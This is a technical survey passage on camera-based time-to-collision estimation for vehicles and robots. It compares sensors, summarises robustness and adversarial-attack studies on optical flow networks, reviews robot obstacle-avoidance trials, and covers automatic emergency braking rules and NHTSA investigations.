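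ScaleFlow++ had the lowest MiD error in a comparison that Ling and colleagues published in 2024. They also tested it against newer methods that use depth. On KITTI's official test, CamLiFlow, which receives depth as well as images, got 2.95% of second-frame depths wrong, while ScaleFlow++ got 3.11% wrong using the same first-frame depth. On moving objects, ScaleFlow++ was slightly ahead, with 8.0% wrong against 8.1%. One camera can apparently track changes in depth on KITTI about as well as methods that use depth, although it still needs another source for the depth itself.

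### Learned and geometric methods on event-camera data

The full version of Li and colleagues' height-ratio network takes both ordinary frames and events, which are the brightness changes that an event camera reports. On eAP, they compared it with several geometric methods that fit a model of image growth to the events alone. For each range, the table gives the network's average relative TTC error and the lowest average error among the geometric methods.

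| True TTC | Network with frames and events | Best geometric method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 s | 16.6% | 37.3% |
| 3 to 6 s | 20.0% | 54.1% |
| 6 to 10 s | 34.1% | 132.4% |
| Moving away | 28.2% | 48.3% |

For a car 2 seconds from collision, the network's average error would be about 0.3 seconds, compared with about 0.75 seconds for STRTTC, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. STRTTC had the lowest error of the geometric methods below 3 seconds, but for 21.6% of objects 6 to 10 seconds away, its estimates were outside the test's range and unusable.

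The difference is much smaller on EvTTC. Li and colleagues chose three scenarios with real cars and high closing speeds, and did not retrain their network. CMax, another geometric method, is included because it came close to STRTTC.

| Scenario | Network | STRTTC | CMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car, medium speed | 8.3% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Stationary car, high speed | 10.6% | 13.7% | 11.1% |
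| Moving car, medium speed | 12.9% | 10.4% | 14.7% |
| Average | 10.6% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

STRTTC was the most accurate of the three when the car ahead was moving. Li and colleagues attribute this to EvTTC's straight roads, which suit the method's simple model of motion. That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the FCWD recordings also show clear roads, and there the full network's error was 5.2% to 6.1%, about half of STRTTC's.

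CMax is accurate, but it takes about 3.6 seconds to calculate each estimate, so a car 3 seconds away would reach the camera before the estimate was ready. STRTTC takes 25 milliseconds and the network takes 13.

The geometric methods were at a disadvantage because they did not receive the ordinary frames. However, in another of Li and colleagues' tests, a simpler network that also received only events and predicted the TTC directly had a MiD error of 79.7 on eAP, compared with 265 for the best geometric method. The extra camera therefore explains only a small part of the difference. Training probably explains much more, because the networks learned from eAP's own traffic, with labels made in the same way as those in the test.

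Shi and colleagues' comparison of Pixel MSE and Deep Scale is a better measure of how much accuracy is lost by using stated rules, because both methods received the same frames and boxes. For a car 2 seconds from collision, their relative errors amount to 0.22 seconds for the rule-based Pixel MSE and 0.13 seconds for Deep Scale, so using rules would add less than a tenth of a second of error on average.

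### How LiDAR and radar compare

The table gives a rough comparison of the sensors for a car 40 metres away, closing at 10 metres per second. The true TTC is 4 seconds, and the table shows how far an error in each sensor's measurements would shift it.

| Sensor | Error | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, frames 0.1 s apart | A quarter of a pixel in the second width | 3.3 to 5.1 s |
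| Stereo pair, frames 0.1 s apart | A quarter of a pixel in the second disparity | 2.3 to 17.8 s |
| LiDAR, scans 0.1 s apart | 2 cm in each distance | 3.9 to 4.1 s |
| Radar, one measurement | 0.4 m in distance and 0.1 m/s in speed | 3.9 to 4.1 s |

The LiDAR figure comes from the specifications of the long-range units on the eAP vehicle, which give a standard deviation of 2 centimetres at 20 metres. If that accuracy holds at 40 metres and the errors in the two scans are independent, the car's measured movement between scans is 1 metre, with a standard deviation of 2.8 centimetres. A single camera would have to measure the car's growth in the image to about a thirtieth of a pixel to match that accuracy.

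This calculation assumes that the LiDAR measures the same part of the car twice, but the laser beams land in different places on each scan, so software has to match the readings. Yang and Ramanan tested several ways of doing this on 42 KITTI scenes. The best network that matched one scan to the next had an average error of 25 centimetres in the motion of each point. When they combined LiDAR distances with the flow and expansion from a single camera, the average error fell to 12 centimetres.

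An error of 25 centimetres entirely in the direction of travel would put the example car's TTC between 3.2 and 5.3 seconds, which is no better than the camera's estimate. Tracking the whole car over several scans gives a much steadier estimate, but, like TSTTC's labels, it lags when the closing speed changes.

Radar avoids this trade-off because it gets the closing speed from the echo's frequency, which an approaching object raises by

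Δf = 2 · v · f₀ / c

where v is the closing speed, f₀ is the radar's frequency and c is the speed of light. For a car radar operating at 77 gigahertz, a closing speed of 10 metres per second raises the frequency by about 5,100 hertz. There is no need to subtract one distance from another, so the percentage error in the TTC is at most about the sum of the percentage errors in distance and speed. The radar errors in the table are assumptions chosen to illustrate this, each equal to 1% of the true value.

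Radar's advantage is greatest when a lead car starts to brake. Half a second into the earlier example, a radar can measure the current closing speed of 3 metres per second, while a camera or LiDAR that compares positions over the past half second gets an average of 1.5. But radar measures only the part of the motion along the line between the sensor and the object, and a fixed speed error matters more when the gap is closing slowly. At a closing speed of 1 metre per second, an error of 0.1 metres per second is 10%.

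A direct comparison would require a camera and a radar to measure the same dangerous approaches, with a third source as the reference. Neither TSTTC nor eAP provides such a comparison. The TSTTC trucks carried five radars, but Shi and colleagues used them to help make the labels and did not evaluate them as a separate method. The eAP vehicle's sensor list has no radar.

Shi and colleagues suggest that highly automated vehicles could use camera-based TTC as a backup when other distance sensors fail. Average accuracy is not enough to judge a camera for this role. A camera with errors of 10% that kept working when the radar missed a vehicle could be far more useful than a more accurate camera that failed at the same moments as the radar. Testing for this requires recordings in which at least one of the sensors fails.

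## Tests under unfamiliar conditions and deliberate attack

An average over ordinary footage can hide a rare but severe failure. If an estimator's relative TTC error is 10% on 99 frames out of 100 and 200% on the other, its average error is only about 12%. In a stress test, the tester looks for such failures by changing one condition, such as the weather, keeping the rest of the scene the same, and measuring how much the output changes.

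Bad weather, unusual motion and deliberate attack need separate tests, because a network can handle one and fail at another. *Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) tested six flow networks in simulated weather. One of the worst was FlowNetCRobust, which other researchers had designed to resist printed patches.

### Weather, light and compression

In *RobustSpring*, Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 frames from Spring, a computer-animated film, and made 20 altered versions of each, with effects such as blur, noise, compression and rain. They then measured how much the alterations changed the flow estimated by each of nine networks. The table gives the results for RAFT and for SEA-RAFT, a later network based on RAFT. SEA-RAFT had the smallest average change of the nine.

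| Condition | RAFT: average change | RAFT: pixels that changed by over 1 pixel | SEA-RAFT: average change | SEA-RAFT: pixels that changed by over 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.9 pixels | 3.5% | 0.2 pixels | 1.7% |
| Defocus blur | 1.0 pixels | 4.7% | 0.2 pixels | 1.5% |
| Motion blur | 2.1 pixels | 14.3% | 1.1 pixels | 13.8% |
| Fog | 2.0 pixels | 12.0% | 1.2 pixels | 11.2% |
| JPEG compression | 3.2 pixels | 37.7% | 4.0 pixels | 34.9% |
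| Gaussian noise | 7.4 pixels | 27.9% | 1.5 pixels | 12.3% |
| Snow | 7.2 pixels | 37.0% | 8.5 pixels | 60.5% |
| Rain | 42.4 pixels | 38.9% | 16.7 pixels | 36.9% |

For TTC, the share of pixels whose flow vectors changed by more than 1 pixel is more informative than the average change, which a few extreme vectors can dominate. A change of 1 pixel is large here because the example car, 4 seconds away, grows by only 1.15 pixels in a tenth of a second. In both networks, this share is about the same for JPEG compression as for rain, although compression causes a far smaller average change. This matters because an engineer can choose how heavily a camera compresses its video.

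These figures measure stability rather than accuracy, so a network that output zero flow for every scene would get a perfect score. The researchers tested each effect at only one strength, which they set using a measure of similarity to the original frame. They let noise reduce that similarity much further than the other effects, so the table is a rough guide to which conditions are worst.

Oei and colleagues checked their noise results against real footage by comparing the noisiest tenth of KITTI's frames with the rest. Networks that performed well under simulated noise generally performed well under real noise. They did not make the same check for rain or snow.

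Rain disturbs the flow well beyond the drops. When Oei and colleagues left out every pixel that the rain had altered, about 90% of the image, the scores changed by at most 5%. With more accurate networks, the errors tend to stay near each drop or flake. This should help with TTC, because a program that fits one growth rate to a whole car can discard a few bad patches but not an error that covers the car.

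Schmalfuss and colleagues also added random weather to real KITTI scenes. RAFT's flow changed on average by 3.1 pixels in snow, 3.0 in fog and 1.5 in rain. Rain was much less damaging here than in *RobustSpring*, which shows how much such results depend on the way the weather is drawn.

There is less evidence on darkness. *WiFlow* (2026), which proposes estimating flow from WiFi signals, tested a RAFT-based network on darkened frames with 3% added noise and found that its accuracy fell as the frames got darker. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in laboratory tests with real lamps, RAFT and another network, PWC-Net, estimated flow poorly when the lamps were below about 30% of full brightness.

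*RobustSpring* does not include glare or moving lights. Reijalt and colleagues took 250 pairs of photographs of motionless scenes, changing the brightness, shadows or glare between frames, so the correct flow was zero everywhere. Networks that did well on these pairs also tended to do well on Slow Flow, a set of real videos, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Because flow compares two frames, effects that vary between them are worth testing separately. Yi, Shi and colleagues (2024) designed seven corruptions that vary over time for *Benchmarking the Robustness of Optical Flow Estimation to Corruptions*.

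Bauer, Bruhn and Schmalfuss (2025), in *On the Generalization of Optical Flow*, tested 20 networks on six datasets and found that the ability to generalise to unfamiliar footage had declined in recent years. Networks that work at several image scales and avoid attention, a mechanism for combining information from distant parts of an image, generalised better than their ordinary accuracy would suggest.

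A second camera may not help in bad weather either. The stereo networks in *RobustSpring* also did worst under noise and weather, so a stereo pair could fail at the same moments as a single camera.

### Motion that was rare in training

Badki and colleagues tested their TTC network on Cityscapes, a set of city street scenes they had not used for training, and published two failures. In one, the car carrying the camera went over a bump, and in the other, an object in view rotated sharply. They explain that the network does poorly on motions that were under-represented in its training data.

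A bump tilts the camera up or down, and one degree of tilt between frames moves the whole image by about 17 pixels. The size of the car ahead hardly changes, so the images still contain the information needed to estimate its TTC, but the network has to match the car to its position in the previous frame, nearly six of the network's 3-by-3-pixel blocks away.

The shift can also look like approach. When a car drives straight ahead on a smooth road, points below the middle of the camera image move down as they get closer. A point 200 pixels below the middle, on an object 4 seconds away, moves down by about 5 pixels in a tenth of a second. A bump can add 17 pixels to that movement or reverse it. If bumps are rare in the training data, a network can learn to treat downward movement in the lower half of the image as a sign of approach and still score well.

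In another published example, the same network handled a turning camera, even though rotation violates the assumptions behind the scaling formula. This fits the training-data explanation, because cars turn corners far more often than they hit large bumps.

A rotating object is harder because its image does change size. A formula based on width alone gave 3.7 seconds to collision for the earlier car, which was turning at 10 degrees per second. If the same car skidded and spun at 60 degrees per second, the formula would give 0.7 seconds, even though the car's centre was getting no closer. A network can learn to correct for rotation, but only for the kinds in its training data.

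Badki and colleagues' training data contained few such examples. The TTC labels came only from KITTI and a synthetic driving dataset.

A geometric estimator that measured only width would also get the spinning car wrong, but one that also measured height, which barely changes, could compare the two and reject the result. The Cityscapes failures show that the network can make these mistakes, but how often it does can't be estimated from two chosen examples.

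### Printed patches, altered weather and infrared lights

An adversary can search for an image change that causes the largest possible error. Bad weather is unlikely to produce such a change by chance, so good results in rain do not rule out a successful attack.

Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, carried out the first attacks of this kind on flow networks. They used about 32,000 KITTI frames to adjust the colours of a small round patch to turn the network's flow vectors as far as possible from their original direction. They then pasted the patch at random positions in KITTI's labelled scenes. The table gives the average flow error in pixels, with a different patch for each network and size.

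| Network | No patch | Patch covering 0.1% of the image | Patch covering 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.6 | 29.1 | 95.3 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.9 | 17.0 | 59.6 |
| PWC-Net | 11.0 | 11.4 | 12.5 |
| SpyNet | 20.3 | 20.6 | 21.0 |

Adversarial patches corrupted the flow estimates of FlowNetC and FlowNet2 far beyond the area they covered. In some cases, a patch covering about 0.5% of the image altered the flow across half of it. These networks compress the whole frame into a small summary and then expand it, which spreads and amplifies the patch's effect. PWC-Net and SpyNet start with a coarse copy of the image and refine the flow at finer scales, where they can correct earlier mistakes.

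Ranjan and colleagues also printed a patch and placed it in front of a camera. This disrupted FlowNetC's optical flow estimates, and the effect vanished when a person covered the patch. They did not measure the size of the error.

Later networks resist this attack much better. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) found that RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer correctly estimated that a patch fixed in the image was motionless, and were hardly affected by it. The paper also tested defences that find and remove a patch before calculating flow. These failed when the attacker designed the patch to get past them, so defences need to be tested against attackers who know how they work.

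Schmalfuss and colleagues attacked optical flow networks with simulated weather. Their program places snowflakes or raindrops in a three-dimensional scene, then adjusts their positions, colours and transparency so that the network estimates as little motion as possible. To a person, the optimised weather looked the same as randomly placed weather. On 115 pairs of frames from the film Sintel, random grey particles changed RAFT's flow by an average of 3.8 pixels, and optimised ones changed it by 8.3. For FlowFormer, the change rose from 2.6 pixels to 5.7.

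The attack is better understood as a search for the worst weather a camera might be used in, because it exists only in digital images and nobody can arrange real snowflakes in this way.

The same researchers made RAFT more resistant to snow by retraining it with ordinary simulated snow in half of its Sintel frames. Random snow then changed its flow estimates by 0.9 pixels instead of 4.2, and snow optimised to disrupt them changed them by 3.8 instead of 9.9. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly. The training also helped with rain, but fog remained as damaging as before, so a developer would have to train for different kinds of weather separately.

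In a recent physical attack, You and colleagues fixed nine infrared lights to a plastic plate, moved it along a track, and filmed it at 30 frames per second. Infrared light is invisible to people but shows up on a camera without an infrared filter. A search program tried brightness patterns on the real plate to find those that most disrupted the optical flow. The researchers then trained a small network to choose the next pattern while the plate was moving.

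The attack made the moving plate harder to see in the flow produced by RAFT and PWC-Net. On a scale where 1 means blank flow, RAFT's output rose from 0.81 to 0.91 with 15 rounds of corrections. The effect weakened in bright light and as the plate moved faster. You and colleagues describe the attack as a threat to autonomous driving, but they tested it only at distances of 30 to 120 centimetres and speeds of up to 33 centimetres per second. The plate also moved across the camera's view, not towards the camera.

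Networks that estimate depth from a single image are also vulnerable to attack. In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* (2020), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues altered digital images so that a network placed a car at about 80 metres instead of 20. If a robot moving at 10 metres per second divided that false distance by its own speed, it would calculate a TTC of about 8 seconds instead of 2. *SAAM* (2023) describes a natural-looking patch that causes a depth error of 60%.

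### What a flow error would do to TTC

None of these attack papers measured the effect on TTC, so the values in the table below are calculated with the two-frame formula. They are for the example car, whose image grows from 45 to 46.15 pixels in a tenth of a second and whose true TTC is 4 seconds.

| Error in the flow | Calculated TTC |
|---|---|
| The whole car shifts by 10 pixels | 4.0 s |
| The right edge moves outward by 1 pixel too much | 2.2 s |
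| The right edge moves outward by half a pixel too little | 7.0 s |
| The right edge moves outward by 1 pixel too little | 29 s |
| All flow on the car falls by half | 7.9 s |
| All flow on the car disappears | Infinite |

An attack that changes the estimated flow at one edge of the car by half a pixel can delay braking by seconds, while one that shifts the flow across the whole car by 10 pixels does no harm. Published flow errors therefore can't be converted into time-to-collision errors. Attacks that make flow disappear are the most worrying, because the car then appears not to be approaching.

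Comparing frames half a second apart protects against some of these errors. Underestimating one edge's motion by a pixel then gives a TTC of 4.6 seconds instead of 29. The longer gap gives little protection against an attack that halves all the flow, which would still produce a TTC of 7.5 seconds.

### Whether geometric estimators are safer

Ranjan and colleagues optimised a patch against two neural networks, intending it to work on several. It raised FlowNetC's error by 492%, but among classical flow methods it raised EpicFlow's error by only 3% and left LDOF's unchanged. This is evidence that attacks on networks do not automatically transfer to classical methods. It doesn't show that those two methods are secure, because the researchers never designed a patch for them.

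The infrared attack changes an object's brightness between frames, but the direct method assumes that this brightness stays constant. In the earlier example, a pixel darkened by 50 grey levels per second, which gave a TTC of 4 seconds. If a light on the object brightened that pixel by 3 grey levels in a tenth of a second, the pixel would darken by only 20 levels per second and the estimated TTC would rise to 10 seconds. Averaging over many pixels would cancel random flicker, but not a pattern designed to brighten the right places.

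An attacker could also show the camera an expanding picture. If a lorry stayed 40 metres ahead and a screen on its back displayed a pattern that grew by 2.6% every tenth of a second, any estimator that measured only the pattern would report a TTC of about 4 seconds. A shrinking pattern is more dangerous because it could cancel the growth in the image of an approaching lorry.

A printed logarithmic spiral on a spinning disc can look as if it is approaching, because rotating the spiral produces the same picture as enlarging it. No formula or network could distinguish rotation from approach from the spiral alone.

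A geometric estimator has the advantage that an engineer can work out this deception from the formula and add a check for it. The lorry's outline doesn't grow with the picture on the screen, so a program can compare the two growth rates and reject the estimate if they disagree. An estimator that uses only the pixels on one vehicle is also immune to a patch elsewhere in the scene, unless a neural network locates the vehicle. With FlowNetC, a patch could corrupt the flow far from it, and the researchers had to examine the network's internal layers to understand why.

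### Networks that report their uncertainty

A network's mistakes could be less dangerous if it also reported the uncertainty of its estimates. Badki and colleagues' network does this to some extent, because its probabilities for different time limits show how wide the range of likely TTCs is. Converting them into a single estimate would leave the braking system without that information.

The probabilities are useful only if they match how often the network is right. Of the cars it gives a 90% probability of taking more than 2 seconds to arrive, about 90% should do so. In their comparisons, Badki and colleagues scored the network's final classifications and TTC values, but not its probabilities. A low error rate doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate, because a network can be right 99% of the time and still assign 100% probability to its wrong answers.

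An engineer would have to test the network's probabilities in rain, at night and on rough roads, as well as on familiar roads. The network learns these probabilities from the same examples as its TTC estimates, so a bump can make an estimate wrong without lowering its probability. The test would also have to count each vehicle once, rather than each pixel, because a thousand pixels on one car can all be wrong for the same reason.

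The fitting error in Yang and Ramanan's system is another possible warning sign. It would probably rise where snow scattered the flow vectors, but it would give no warning if an attack halved all the flow on a car and so raised the TTC from 4 seconds to nearly 8.

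## Trials on robots and the record of road vehicles

An error in a TTC estimate matters if it changes what a vehicle does. A robot that steers towards the side with more room can tolerate rough estimates, but a car that brakes at a set TTC may brake too late or unnecessarily if the estimate is wrong. Two robot studies from 2026 used TTC estimates in obstacle-avoidance systems. Cars with automatic braking have been driven much farther than the robots, but their record is harder to interpret because crash reports and complaints rarely include the TTC that the software calculated.

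### Steering a robot with coarse depths

Boretti and colleagues designed MobileNeTTT to steer a small wheeled robot along corridors and around obstacles. Its network divides the view into a 20-by-10 grid and estimates a depth for each cell, with a confidence value that is low where nothing is in range. The program then divides each depth by the robot's known speed to estimate the time to collision. On a small processor made for robots, the network takes about 10 milliseconds per estimate.

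To steer, the robot averages the times on each side of the image and turns towards the side with the longer average. The bigger the difference, the faster it turns, which keeps it near the middle of a corridor. The program adjusts the boundaries of the two regions to the scene. It finds the grid column with the longest time, then searches outwards on each side for the first column whose time is at least 10% shorter.

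The researchers compared this with their earlier system, which uses the Lucas–Kanade method, a classical way of tracking distinctive points. The first two rows of the table give the mean squared error in simulated images, and the other rows give the number of runs in which the robot reached its goal.

| Test | Lucas–Kanade system | MobileNeTTT |
|---|---|---|
| Error without camera rotation | 1.40 | 0.01 |
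| Error on the full test set, including rotation | 7.42 | 0.02 |
| Simulated L-shaped corridor | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Simulated obstacle course | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Simulated people walking about | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Real obstacle course | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The robot drove through the real course, which was in a laboratory, at 0.3 metres per second. Four successes in five runs are encouraging because the network had trained only on simulated scenes. But with so few runs, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in MobileNeTTT's favour about one time in ten if the two systems were equally good.

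Chance can't explain the simulated results, but the comparison favoured MobileNeTTT in several ways. The older system used Lucas–Kanade, a method from 1981, and the researchers did not test a modern flow network. The older system could measure TTC only while the robot was driving straight, and it got no information from blank walls. MobileNeTTT also received the robot's speed, which flow-based methods don't need to estimate TTC, and its test images came from the same simulator as its training images. Some of the improvement in steering may have come from MobileNeTTT's adjustable image regions, since the older system averaged over fixed ones.

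The steering results are also weak evidence about TTC in particular. At a constant speed, TTC is depth divided by a constant, so a robot that steered by depth, with its response scaled to match, would have made exactly the same turns.

This helps explain how the robot avoided walking people, even though dividing distance by its own speed is correct only for stationary objects. Suppose a person 4 metres ahead walks towards the robot at 1.2 metres per second while the robot drives at 0.8. They will meet in 2 seconds, but the program calculates 5. The robot can still turn the right way, because its steering depends only on which side has more room. A braking system that waited for the calculated time to fall to 2 seconds would start braking when the person was 1.6 metres away, 0.8 seconds before contact.

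### Tracking points from a walking robot

In *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots*, Jagnandan, Haile and colleagues measured the closing speed instead of assuming it. They used recordings of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, walking through forests and city streets. A pretrained network, UniDepth, estimated the depth of every pixel in metres.

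The program follows a limited number of distinctive points because neither RAFT's optical flow nor phase correlation, a classical method of measuring image shifts, could align successive depth maps reliably. Two other pretrained networks find the points and match them from frame to frame. Once the program has tracked a point for five frames, it uses the estimated depths to place the point in three dimensions. An optimisation step then adjusts the points so that their positions are consistent with one another across the five frames, and fitting a straight line to each point's positions gives its velocity.

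The program then calculates each point's TTC, ignoring points more than 20 metres away and those that will pass more than 3 metres from the camera. If the shortest remaining TTC is below 1 second, the robot should move away from that point. Spot usually walks at about 1 metre per second, so it has about a metre in which to react.

In the 12 test recordings, LiDAR measured a TTC below 1 second in 482 frames. The program flagged 185 of these, or 38%. It also flagged 190 safe frames, so 49% of its alarms were correct. Its detection rate varied widely between recordings, from all 8 dangerous frames at one skatepark to none of the 14 at an art museum.

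The program did better when scored by obstacle instead of by frame, flagging 20 of the 22 obstacles at least once. Jagnandan and colleagues argue that a real robot would begin to move away at the first alarm, so later misses would not matter. That is reasonable, but under this scoring an alarm 0.1 seconds before contact, which would be useless, counts as much as one 0.9 seconds before.

The program chose a correct escape direction in 84% of the dangerous frames it flagged. A direction counted as correct if it was within 90 degrees of the one calculated from LiDAR, so a random choice would be correct half the time.

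Many of the misses happened because the program had no TTC, having tracked no point on the obstacle for the required five frames. Usually the matching networks had lost the points. Sometimes an error in the depth network's output made a point appear to jump more than 2 metres between frames, which makes the program restart its tracking. In the recording the researchers used to tune the system, one bad depth map left a tree branch without a TTC for this reason. Shortening the tracking period created many false alarms and recovered few of the missed frames.

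In other cases, the program tracked the points correctly but calculated the wrong TTC because the depths were wrong. The optimisation step finds the positions that best fit the depths it receives, so consistent depth errors produce wrong positions and velocities. Extreme errors of this kind also caused most of the false alarms.

Because the system has separate steps, the researchers could trace individual misses to the step that failed, and they suggest replacing the point tracker. They have not yet run the system on a live robot, where computation time would reduce the margin further.

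### How a small false-alarm rate adds up

The 190 false alarms came from about 40,100 safe frames, a rate of 0.47%. This rate would be intolerable in a road car. A camera recording 10 frames per second takes 36,000 frames an hour, so the car would get about 170 false alarms an hour.

Nearly all of its alarms would also be false. About half the alarms in Spot's recordings were right because 1.2% of the frames were dangerous. Suppose that only one frame in 100,000 is dangerous on ordinary roads. A million frames, or about 28 hours of driving, would include 10 dangerous ones. The program would flag about 4 of those and about 4,700 safe ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real.

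A car can reduce needless braking by waiting for alarms in several successive frames before it brakes. If false alarms in different frames were independent, three in a row would occur about once every 260 hours. But a shadow or a bad depth map often affects several successive frames. If every false alarm had a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 170 false alarms would form about 85 episodes, and about 21 of these would last for three frames or more. The car would still brake needlessly every three minutes or so, and waiting for the third frame would delay braking by 0.2 seconds when it was needed.

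If a car driven an hour a day braked at every alarm without waiting, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 13 million frames to brake needlessly only once a year. That rate is roughly 60,000 times lower than the one in Spot's recordings. A million such cars would still brake needlessly about a million times a year.

### When a car has to start braking

Braking later also reduces false alarms, because more of the harmless situations have passed by then, but the car still needs room to stop. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes automatic emergency braking (AEB) as a system that uses sensors to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver has not. A typical system has two or more TTC thresholds, warning the driver at a longer one and braking at a shorter one. It also has to check that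 the object is in the car's path.

The braking threshold must rise with speed. A car closing at speed v on a stationary object and slowing at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Dividing by v gives the TTC at the last moment when braking can still prevent the crash:

τ = v / (2a)

With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, this limit is 0.6 seconds at 10 metres per second and 1.7 seconds at 27.7 metres per second (about 100 km/h or 62 mph). Brakes take a few tenths of a second to reach full force, so the software must trigger them slightly earlier.

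At low speed, the software can wait until the object is only a few metres away and its growth in the image is easy to measure, but at high speed it must decide while the object is still far off. If the example car is stationary and the camera approaches at 100 km/h, the car is 55 metres away and about 32 pixels wide two seconds before impact, and it grows by 1.7 pixels in the next tenth of a second. An error of up to a quarter of a pixel in the second width measurement can shift the estimated TTC to anywhere between 1.8 and 2.3 seconds.

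An overestimate of this size could make the software brake too late. If it starts braking 0.3 seconds after the last safe moment, the car travels another 8 metres at full speed and hits the stationary vehicle at just over 40 km/h.

### Track tests and the US braking rule

AEB is now standard on nearly all new cars in the United States, but the voluntary pledge that 20 carmakers made in 2016 set a low minimum for its performance. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, describes the pledge. A system met the pledge's braking requirement if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car needs about six times as much distance to stop from 62 mph as from 25 mph.

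Many current systems do much better. In 2024, IIHS introduced a harder test at higher speeds, adding a motorcycle and a semitrailer to the car as targets. The motorcycle is particularly hard for a camera. A motorcycle 0.8 metres wide has an image less than half as wide as the example car's at the same distance, so a given pixel error causes more than twice the error in TTC.

Euro NCAP tests cars approaching stationary, slower and braking cars. In one of its established braking tests, both cars travel at 50 km/h, 12 metres apart, until the lead car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the car behind kept its speed, it would hit the lead car 2 seconds later. One second into the braking, the TTC is still 1.5 seconds. Since 2026, Euro NCAP has scored automatic braking under a crash-avoidance heading that also covers pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

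The United States adopted a much stricter rule in 2024, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, but carmakers do not have to comply yet. It requires automatic braking for vehicles and pedestrians, plus collision warnings, on all new light vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), an amendment to the rule. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight. The rule also includes tests in which a car must not brake, such as driving over a steel plate.

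The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, petitioned a federal court to review the rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in April in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form. NHTSA had also postponed tougher braking tests in its consumer ratings by one model year (NHTSA, 2025).

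On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

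NHTSA based the proposal partly on preliminary tests of 2025 models, whose automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Time-to-collision estimates from a single camera should also be least reliable at high speed, but the announcement covers AEB systems in general, so it is not evidence that camera-only cars did worse than others.

The agency is also asking for data on needless braking. A track test can show whether a car brakes for a particular steel plate. But in the example of one needless braking a year, the fault occurs once in 365 hours of driving, so it could easily take several hundred hours on ordinary roads to appear.

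Using crash statistics from ordinary driving, IIHS researchers have found that cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without it. This is good evidence that AEB prevents crashes. However, the cars in these studies used various combinations of cameras, radar and LiDAR, so the result can't be credited to TTC estimates from a single camera.

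### Missed vehicles

Tesla has the best-documented record of driving without radar, although its cars use several cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. The document covers Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. It does not describe how the software estimates TTC.

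NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust or mist. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD gave no warning that its cameras were impaired until just before impact, if at all. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A better formula for TTC would not have helped, because the software had no vehicle to apply it to. Spot's program had the same problem when it lost track of an obstacle.

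Tesla has since updated the software that detects poor visibility. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA thinks the true number of crashes could be higher, because gaps in Tesla's data made them hard to identify consistently.

In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that often leads to a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The opening document, NHTSA (2026), adds six recent incidents that may be related.

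*NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in September 2026 NHTSA began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to existing cars, over five crashes into stopped vehicles. The crashes killed 3 people and injured 11.

A stopped vehicle on a fast road is the hard case for a two-frame TTC estimate, but a car can hit one for other reasons. Its software may fail to detect the vehicle, place it in the wrong lane, or calculate the right TTC and then not brake. The number of crashes cannot be used to separate these causes from a wrong TTC estimate.

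### Needless braking

In June 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year investigation into Teslas that slowed suddenly on clear roads, a fault that drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 cars from 2021 and 2022, with reports on about 25,900 of them. The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions.

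Two details suggest that the cameras were the cause. Many drivers reported sunny conditions with shadows on the road, and some of Tesla's data matched the timing of its switch to cameras alone. Shadows can mislead an estimator that assumes constant brightness, but they can also make a detector report an object that isn't there, and the investigation did not establish which happened. Complaints rose after publicity about the braking, so their number is a poor measure of how often it occurred.

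Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to reduce the braking. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little danger to drivers, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

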